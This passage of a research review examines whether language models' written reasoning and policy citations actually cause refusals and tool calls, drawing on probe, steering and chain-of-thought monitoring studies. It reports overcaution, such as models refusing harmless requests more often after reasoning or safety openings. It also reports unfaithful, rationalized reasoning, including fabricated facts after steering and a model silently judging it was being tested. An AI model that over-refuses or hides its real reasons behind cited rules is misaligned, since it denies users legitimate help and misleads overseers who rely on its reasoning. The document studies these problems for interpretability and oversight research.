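Post-hoc rationalization can't explain this, because the models didn't have the answer before they started writing. The patient's sex and the thyroxine field had most of their influence through the reasoning, which didn't cite them as reasons. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the missing fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer, the effect was about 7% of the total for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The models had at most 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

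Bürger and colleagues conclude that needing to reason about a task is different from needing to reason about a particular factor in it. This also applies to rules. For example, o1 probably had to write out its reasoning to decode the cipher, but not to recognise that a request to dodge the police was a violation.

A model is more likely to rely on its written reasoning to apply a rule that has conditions and exceptions. Suppose a policy lets a company give a customer's address to a relative whom the customer has listed as a contact. If the customer has since withdrawn consent, staff may release the address only in a medical emergency. The model has to find the contact list, compare two dates and, depending on the result, decide whether the situation counts as an emergency. The number of conditions matters less than whether each depends on the last, since a network can check several independent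 conditions at once.

Researchers could measure which kind of case they have by making the model answer immediately, without reasoning. But with only two options, refusing or complying, a model will often be right by luck, and a refusal will rarely meet the 1% threshold. A better test would use a batch of cases that differ in one condition at a time and check whether the model gets the whole pattern right without written reasoning. If it does, it may not need its citations, even for a complicated clause. If it succeeds only with written reasoning, the reasoning helps, most likely through the sentences that compare the dates and check the exception. The sentence announcing that the policy requires a refusal could still have no effect on the answer.

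Training can also change how much of its reasoning a model writes out. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning that still reached correct answers. On hard science questions, a judge model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. So a model may need only to mention a rule that another model, or an earlier version of itself, had to work through in writing.

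### Moral reasons before and after a decision

Moral dilemmas are a useful comparison because models readily cite principles for their choices. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will hit one of two groups. They asked models either to reason and then decide or to decide and then explain. A judge model sorted the reasons into those based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and those based on rules, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law.

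They scored each set of reasons as the outcome-based share minus the rule-based share. The average was 0.052 for reasoning written before the decision and 0.230 for explanations written after it. The earlier reasoning was more rule-based, but outcome-based reasons were still slightly more common in both. Rule-based reasons were more common in the earlier reasoning only for some categories, such as dilemmas about gender.

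Models made different decisions depending on whether they reasoned before or after deciding. On a scale from 0 to 1 for saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Because the two sets of reasons accompany different choices, they don't show that models decide by rules and then justify the same choices by outcomes. Surprisingly, the models that gave more rule-based reasons also saved more lives. This may be partly because appeals to equality, which count as rule-based, were strongly associated with saving the larger group.

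Stated reasons correlated more strongly with choices when models gave them before choosing. Samway and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning before a decision is more faithful than explanation afterward, but they add that they can't establish causality. The pattern also looks different in models trained to reason, which generally gave more outcome-based reasons than their ordinary counterparts. Few of the rule-based reasons resemble a citation of a specification. For example, "Save the vulnerable" is a moral consideration with no corresponding clause for researchers to rewrite.

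Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call moral ventriloquism. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, and had judge models grade the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The judges placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Each model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next.

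The uniform style fits what we would expect from deliberative alignment, but it is weak evidence that principles don't drive the models' choices. A person who sincerely argued from human rights in all six dilemmas would also stay at the same stage. Kasat and colleagues concede that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training rewards and that their judges had similar training.

More relevantly, they found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, paired high-stage justifications with choices they considered typical of lower stages. This mismatch doesn't necessarily show a gap between reason and decision, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices, and someone can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to, at any stage. Across all 13 models, justifications and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Kasat and colleagues describe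 their conclusion as correlational, and neither study tested whether changing a principle would change the choice.

### Explanation and monitoring

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation without separate checks. They set four conditions for a faithful one: each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, the steps include every critical cause, and the reasoning meets the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. A cited rule could fail any of these conditions. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods treated the reasoning as a true account of what the model did.

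In one of their examples, which involves no hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with internal features that resemble a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That method is correct, but the model probably described it because people explain addition that way. A model that refuses a request could cite the standard policy for the same reason.

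Defenders of monitoring mostly accept these findings but ask whether the reasoning contains enough to catch bad behaviour. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did about as well on the trivial clues, which models often failed to mention. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought far outperformed monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Barez and colleagues also recommend continuing to use the reasoning for monitoring.

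The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, but for rule citations the objection from Barez and colleagues is the stronger argument. When a model writes "Let's hack", it gives a monitor good evidence that it plans to, because it has little other reason to write that. But a model trained on examples that cite a policy may say that a policy requires its answer merely because it learned to write that way. Korbak and colleagues allow for this difference. They think that where a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can detect some misbehaviour but can't provide strong evidence of safety.

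METR's detector also worked because METR knew which runs had used a clue and could check the detector's results against them. A detector for rationalized citations would need similar labels, identifying refusals that the cited rule is known not to have caused. Researchers can sometimes get these labels by changing the rule and rerunning the case, but not by reading more transcripts.

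## Is the decision made before the reasoning is written?

A model's activations might show whether it had made a decision before it wrote any reasoning, which a transcript can't show. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from the activations. They also use steering, which pushes the activations in one direction, to see whether the decision changes.

### Probes and steering vectors

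To train a probe, researchers run a model on many prompts and record its activations at one layer and one token as a vector x. They label each run with what the model went on to do, for example y = 1 if it refused and y = 0 if it complied. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which learns a vector of weights w and predicts

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ŷ is the predicted probability of refusal, and training adjusts w to minimise the average of −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ). The researchers then test the probe on runs they left out of training. They keep the probe simple because a large classifier might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations.

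The usual score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen run that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. If a model complies in 87% of runs, a probe that always predicts compliance is 87% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

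A high AUROC shows that the activations predict the decision, not that they cause it. To test for causation, researchers average the activations over the runs that ended each way and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this steering vector to its activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model toward refusal and a negative α pushes it away. As a control, researchers add a vector of similar length that is unrelated to the decision, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's output.

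### Tool calls

A model that can call tools, such as a weather look-up, has to decide whether to call one or reply in text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this decision in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used When2Call and a set of problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), two benchmarks that include requests none of the available tools can meet.

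The probes predicted the decision at the last position before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then built a steering vector from the activations before the reasoning and tried it on 100 new cases in each direction. At the strongest setting, it changed this share of decisions:

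| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered toward a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was set_volume. Without steering, the model said it couldn't play music. With steering toward a tool call, it noted in its reasoning that the request was about playing music, not volume. It then decided, with almost no argument, that set_volume must be the right function and set the volume to 100.

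Steering in the other direction, away from a tool call, produced something even closer to a rationalized rule citation. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model called the search tool after a few sentences. With steering, it treated the tool documentation's example of a city, "New York, NY", as a possible requirement to name the state, and replied that the query was incomplete.

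Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare responses produced with and without steering. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the two judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other five it acknowledged a constraint and dismissed it. Models dismissed constraints more often on BFCL, in 16 of 38 cases for Qwen3-4B and 20 of 47 for GLM-Z1-9B. When steering suppressed a call, the models more often wavered or deliberated at length. The judging was not blind to which response was steered, which may have biased it toward finding rationalization.

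Models can evidently argue for a decision that experimenters have imposed on them. That is weaker evidence that they normally decide before reasoning, because the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its decision. Part of the steering's effect also seems to have come through the reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the same steering changed only 18% and 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning on. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, turning it off should have made little difference. However, reasoning also made the outputs longer, which gave the steering vector more tokens to act on and could explain some of the difference.

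### Answers that precede step-by-step reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar early signals in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are not reasoning models, so the prompt told them to think step by step. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim about sport is plausible or whether an action is socially appropriate. The probe measured how closely the activations at the end of the prompt lined up with the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, rather than using logistic regression.

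For Gemma 2 9B, the answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

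When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. So a model may not need its reasoning to reach an answer, but contrary reasoning can still change that answer.

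Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along random vectors of the same length. Cox and colleagues sorted the resulting faulty reasoning into three kinds. In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the new answer, as when one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, as when one model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. In hallucination, a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. The judge model labelled 108 of 200 randomly sampled steered runs as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, so more than half of the sample looks more like damaged reasoning than skilled rationalization.

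The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at first judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate. After steering, it confabulated a justification by equating telling on people with whistleblowing, which it called commendable. It appealed to a sensible norm but misdescribed the case to fit it. A model could make the same error in a refusal by citing a real policy clause that doesn't cover the request.

Cox and colleagues interpret non-entailment as a sign that the answer bypasses the reasoning, because the answer changed while the reasoning stayed largely correct. But they also steered the answer's tokens, so, as they acknowledge, the steering vector may have changed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier commitment.

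The method worked much less well on gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning model that OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. Probes predicted its answers less well than those of the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed only slightly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle more of their answers in the chain of thought. The weak steering result may instead be due to the model's mixture-of-experts architecture. Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their own steering experiments because that architecture requires a different technique. Their probes did predict its tool calls well, even before it began to reason.

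### Why a predictable decision may not be an early one

A probe can predict a decision that the model hasn't made yet. Suppose a model refuses every request for a home address, but only after reasoning about a privacy clause. A probe that only detects such requests would predict its refusals with an AUROC of 1 before the first word of reasoning, even though the reasoning produces every refusal.

A high score may also mean only that the cases are easy. Before the first reasoning token, the activations depend on nothing but the prompt, so every rollout of a prompt starts from the same activations. A probe at that point can estimate how often the model will refuse, but it can't tell which rollouts will end in refusal. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The best possible probe then has an AUROC of

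0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90,

where the second term counts ties as half. If the refusal rates are 70% and 30%, the best possible score is 0.70. Very high scores like those for tool calls therefore imply that few of the test cases were close calls. Borderline requests, where a rule citation has the most room to matter, are the ones where a probe at the prompt has to do badly.

Even when the outcome is predictable, the reasoning may help the model reach it. Cox and colleagues could predict Qwen 2.5 7B's answers about anachronisms almost perfectly from its activations before it reasoned (AUROC 1.000). Yet reasoning raised its accuracy on that task from 75.2% to 87.0%. The activations apparently already contained the necessary information, but the model used it better after writing out its reasoning.

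### The word about to be written

A probe applied partway through the reasoning may detect what the model is about to mention rather than what it has decided. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026) by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the candidate the model was about to name. They applied both probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named its final answer.

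On a synthetic reasoning task, the probes for Qwen3.5-4B identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time (23.4% by guessing) but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (18.6% by guessing). The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate analysis of Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the final answer did no better than guessing sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

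Han and colleagues also took the activations from just before one candidate's name and inserted them just before another's. This changed the name the model wrote next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%. The 70% figure is unsurprising, because the activations just before a name have to determine that name. They call the experiment exploratory.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions. The final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the model would mention, and it was predictable even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from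 the first experiment, and they can't say which difference reversed the result.

The criticism is weaker for probes placed before the reasoning, where the next words are usually a neutral opening such as "The user is asking". It matters a lot for probes placed just before a rule citation, because the model is about to write that a policy forbids the request. A probe for refusal may respond to those upcoming words whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

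### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a decision that was barely predictable before the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

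The comparison with a text-only classifier matters because activations always carry information about the prompt, so a probe can score well by picking up clues that are visible in the text. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the prompt predicted that version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. The method can therefore find an early decision when there is one, which makes the low score for the reasoning model more convincing.

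The rise to 0.976 is less informative because the model has often written down which way it is leaning by the end of its reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point may only detect what the text already states. They also tested the reasoning's influence by changing it. Cutting it short altered many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler altered even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones, which suggests that its content had a modest effect.

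Another probe predicted what kind of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. It was most accurate before the reasoning began and became less accurate as the reasoning went on. The model may therefore recognise the type of situation first and decide what to do later. A model could handle a policy similarly, classifying a request as a privacy matter before reasoning and then working out in its reasoning whether the policy allows it.

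Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family, so the difference between the two studies probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Whether a tool fits a request is usually clear-cut, while the right moment to interrupt a conversation is a matter of judgment.

### Predicting refusals

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. They used a probe on these activations to predict whether the response would be safe, meaning a refusal. They scored the probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the probe predicted.

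For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 score was about 50 when it was given none of the reasoning, and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 when it was given all of it. Guessing at the correct overall rate scored 27 on the same benchmark. So refusals were partly predictable from the request alone, but much of the signal built up as the model reasoned.

The probe also did better than monitors that read the text. On the full reasoning of s1.1-7B, its F1 was 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, and it beat human annotators in a smaller test. The text often predicted the response poorly. In one run, an s1.1 model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful answer. If it had refused, a reader could easily have mistaken that statement for the cause.

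Chan and colleagues note that their results could reflect a correlation with no causal link. The models' developers had fine-tuned them for mathematical and scientific reasoning with no further safety training, so, unlike o1, they had not learned to reason about a policy. A probe that works from the request alone may also be responding to how dangerous the request looks. Steering a refusal while holding the written reasoning fixed would test more directly whether an internal leaning controls the refusal.

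### How a rule can act before the reasoning

Even if a model did decide to refuse before writing its reasoning, the rule it cites wouldn't necessarily be a rationalization, because that rule may have inclined it to refuse. Similarly, a shop clerk who knows the refund policy well may recognise a forbidden refund at once and recall the exact clause only afterward.

An early decision is evidence against the narrower claim that the sentence citing the rule produced the refusal. It doesn't rule that claim out, because the models that Cox and colleagues tested often abandoned an early answer when the reasoning contradicted it. Citing a rule could likewise reinforce a leaning toward refusal that the model would otherwise have abandoned.

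Researchers could test whether a rule shaped the early leaning by changing the rule and measuring the leaning with a probe. They would train the probe to predict refusal on requests unrelated to privacy, then apply it to the brother's request for a customer's address, once with a clause that forbids giving out addresses and once with a clause that allows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe's estimated probability of refusal before the reasoning is 0.9 under the first clause and 0.2 under the second. The rule would then be influencing the model before it writes anything. If the estimate is 0.9 under both, the leaning comes from something else, perhaps the words "home address", and any effect of the rule has to come later.

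The probe has to be trained on other topics because one trained on these two prompts could score perfectly by detecting only which clause was present. As with any reversed rule, the result is clearest when the rule appears only in the prompt.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Tools that translate activations into words could in principle show whether a particular rule is active in a model before the model cites it.

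*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's activations into text. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

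The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though. A description such as "this request violates the privacy policy" might help rebuild the vector only because the clause and the refusal usually occur together. The translation could then repeat the rationalization in the model's written reasoning.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

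Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But in those five runs, the oracle answered "walk" right before the model recommended driving, so it may have been detecting the influence of the short distance rather than a decision. The samples are also very small.

The oracle's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Jo tested it on activations that included the recommendation itself. It was right in 11 of 16 runs when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give. Before using an oracle to determine whether a policy caused a refusal, an auditor would have to show that it answers that exact question correctly in cases where the cause is known.

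Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to identify the concepts represented there. Such a map is less able to produce a plausible but unfounded explanation. But a readout of "policy" or "privacy" wouldn't show that either concept affected the decision.

Anthropic has given this work higher priority as its models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less, and therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

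## Does the reasoning as a whole change whether a model refuses?

One way to measure how much the written reasoning affects refusals is to have a model write several chains of thought for the same prompt and see whether it refuses after some but not others. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* does this with four open models. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are distilled from larger models. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, was trained with reinforcement learning and is the only one that went through deliberative alignment.

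### Five chains of thought, five answers each

The researchers collected 1,946 prompts from five public benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of these, they added 500 more borderline prompts for this comparison. Each model wrote five independent chains of thought per prompt and then five answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge model, which saw the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, scored each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scored 0, and a compliant answer scored higher the more specific and convincing it was.

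They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt, pooled across chains, with the standard deviation among answers that share a chain, averaged over the chains. In the paper's example, a prompt has two chains, and every answer scores 0 after one and 1 after the other. The pooled standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each chain is 0, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. If both chains led to the same mix of refusals and compliance, the two figures would be about equal.

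| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning reduced the spread in all four models and almost eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. This is causal evidence because every chain for a given prompt starts from the same activations, so a consistent difference between the answers that follow two chains must come from what the model wrote in them.

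However, part of the drop in the distilled models may be an artefact of small samples. If 24 of the 25 answers to a prompt are refusals and one complies fully by chance, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.2. But four of the five chains have no spread, so the average standard deviation within chains is below 0.1, even though the reasoning made no difference. A fall by half is therefore weak evidence on its own that the reasoning affects refusals.

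Two other results are much harder to explain this way. The spread in gpt-oss-20b fell by more than 90%, and every model had some prompts with a pooled standard deviation near 0.5 but almost no spread within chains. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the five answers within each chain would agree in all five chains for only about one prompt in a million.

The near-determinism of gpt-oss-20b is also less surprising given that its reasoning can state the decision before the answer begins. One published trace includes the statement that a request is disallowed, the policy category it falls under, and the statement that the model must refuse. Almost any answer that follows such statements will be a refusal. The figure of 0.003 shows that the answer follows the reasoning, but not which part of the reasoning determined the answer.

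### Prompts that always end in refusal

If all 25 answers to a prompt are refusals, both standard deviations are zero. This could happen because the model decided to refuse before it wrote anything, or because it worked through the request each time and reached the same decision. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity in a footnote.

We therefore can't learn from such prompts whether the reasoning matters. This is a serious limit for gpt-oss-20b, whose outcomes hardly varied on most prompts, and for studying rule citations generally. Models probably cite their policy most confidently when a request flagrantly violates it, but this method doesn't work there because the outcome doesn't vary. Studying those cases requires an intervention that makes the model do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

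### How early the outcome settles

The researchers looked for when the outcome became fixed, using the prompts where the choice of chain mattered most. They sampled 32 of these prompts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for gpt-oss-20b. They cut each chain after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut.

In the distilled Llama model, the ten runs often agreed after a single sentence. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with each of these opening sentences and sampled 15 completions. Openings with almost the same meaning led to opposite outcomes. For one request about a crime, an opening that described someone asking about it had an average score of 0.00, while one that described the model trying to work out how a person might do it averaged 0.98. In the published examples, openings that attributed the request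 to someone else scored between 0 and 0.07, while those that took the task up as the model's own scored between 0.18 and 0.99.

The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. Both models may have learned from the teacher's reasoning to associate certain openings with certain endings, but the researchers didn't test the teacher.

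An even shorter opening can reduce harmful compliance. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the same Llama model begin its reasoning with one safety-related word, and its rate of harmful compliance on a standard benchmark fell from 37% to 4%. With an eight-token opening, the rate fell only to about 11%. Beginning with a fixed safety phrase also raised the model's rate of needless refusals on a separate test from 5% to 22%. These openings contain no rule, and they seem to make the model more cautious in general rather than better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones.

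So the text causes the outcome, but the rule doesn't explain why one run refuses and another complies. The request and any rule the model has learned are the same in both runs, and only the phrasing differs. A rule could still play a part if the opening determines whether the model applies it, though the model would then be applying it in only some runs of the same request. In that case, reversing the rule would turn the refusals that follow one opening into compliance and leave the other runs unchanged. The distilled Llama model may have no rule to apply, since its developers document no safety training for it.

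In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled gradually during the reasoning. A policy recalled halfway through could therefore have affected the decision, but many small influences unrelated to any policy would produce the same gradual pattern. The paper suggests that distillation may teach a model to produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as it. However, the two models also differ in size, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to training alone.

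### Changes of mind that change nothing

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) attributes a smaller role to the reasoning. The study tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which were designed to look harmful. A probe at the first reasoning token could already predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95.

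They also wrote eight chains per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

4q(1 − q)

measures how much they disagree, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. All four models were already below 0.2 at the first cut, and Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly continues a course set early on.

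However, this measure only compares answers from the same cut with each other. If a chain led to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight compliant answers when complete, it would score 0 both times, even though the reasoning had reversed the decision.

Ri and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment. In 15% to 34% of rollouts, the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. The rest nearly always changed the rate in the direction the reasoning implied. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that models rarely explore both sides of a safety question. Their reasoning usually stays safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp",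 and when it turns harmful, the answer tends to become harmful too.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that gpt-oss-20b settles on its decision gradually. That finding came from 32 prompts chosen because their outcomes varied so much, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over a much broader set. The opening may largely settle whether the model refuses most requests, while leaving both outcomes possible for a few.

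Ri and colleagues also compared 32 answers to each prompt with the reasoning turned on to 32 with it turned off. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. It made three of the models more compliant overall, but it made gpt-oss-20b refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

If gpt-oss-20b's reasoning applied its policy accurately, we would expect it to increase refusals of harmful requests and reduce refusals of harmless ones. An increase in both looks more like general caution. It could also mean that the model faithfully applied a policy that is too broad, since many of the harmless prompts resembled violations.

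### Fixing, removing and rewriting the reasoning

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, intervened on requests that the model always refuses. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused under normal conditions. They then steered its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Steering | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
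|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Rewritten by the model under steering | 94% |
| Off | Taken from the steered runs | 48% |

Steering the model's activations reversed far fewer refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, so the reasoning was helping to sustain them. Nearly half of the refusals disappeared when the model received the rewritten reasoning without steering, which shows that refusal in this model depends on the text as well as the activations.

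These figures fit the earlier formulas for direct and mediated effects, with steering as the cause and the reasoning as the intermediate step. The total effect is 94 points, the direct effect is 39 and the effect mediated by the reasoning is 48. The direct and mediated effects add up to 87, 7 points less than the total, so the two routes slightly reinforce each other. Rewriting the reasoning contributes 48 points if it comes before steering and 55 if it comes after, both a little over half of the total.

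The comparison between 39% and 70% is less reliable. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with the reasoning removed and the steering off, so some of the increase may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar format. They also tested only one model, which, unlike gpt-oss-20b, didn't learn to reason about a policy.

The researchers also didn't identify which part of the reasoning sustained the refusals. In the samples they inspected, the original reasoning emphasised ethical justifications and the steered reasoning left them out. But they didn't test whether deleting the justifications would make the model comply. The justifications may have sustained the refusals, or something else in the text may have.

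*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports a related intervention, in which removing the part of the activations associated with refusal increased harmful compliance in all four models, including gpt-oss-20b. The effect was less reliable than in chat models that don't reason, and the intervention typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In the published gpt-oss-20b example, the model no longer cited the policy or refused, and its reasoning instead raised the possibility that the user was a scientist with a legitimate purpose. The intervention may have removed the refusal by removing the citation, or it may have removed each separately.

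### Answers that seem to bypass the reasoning

Some experiments suggest that written reasoning can have almost no influence on the answer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured this in 11 models, mainly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. They ran each model on a question with reasoning and again without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell (Δ_reasoning). As a control, they did the same at randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning (Δ_control). The score for a layer is

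(Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control),

with negative and negligible values set to zero. A score near 1 means that the answer depends on the activations at the reasoning tokens far more than on those elsewhere, and 0 means that it depends on them no more.

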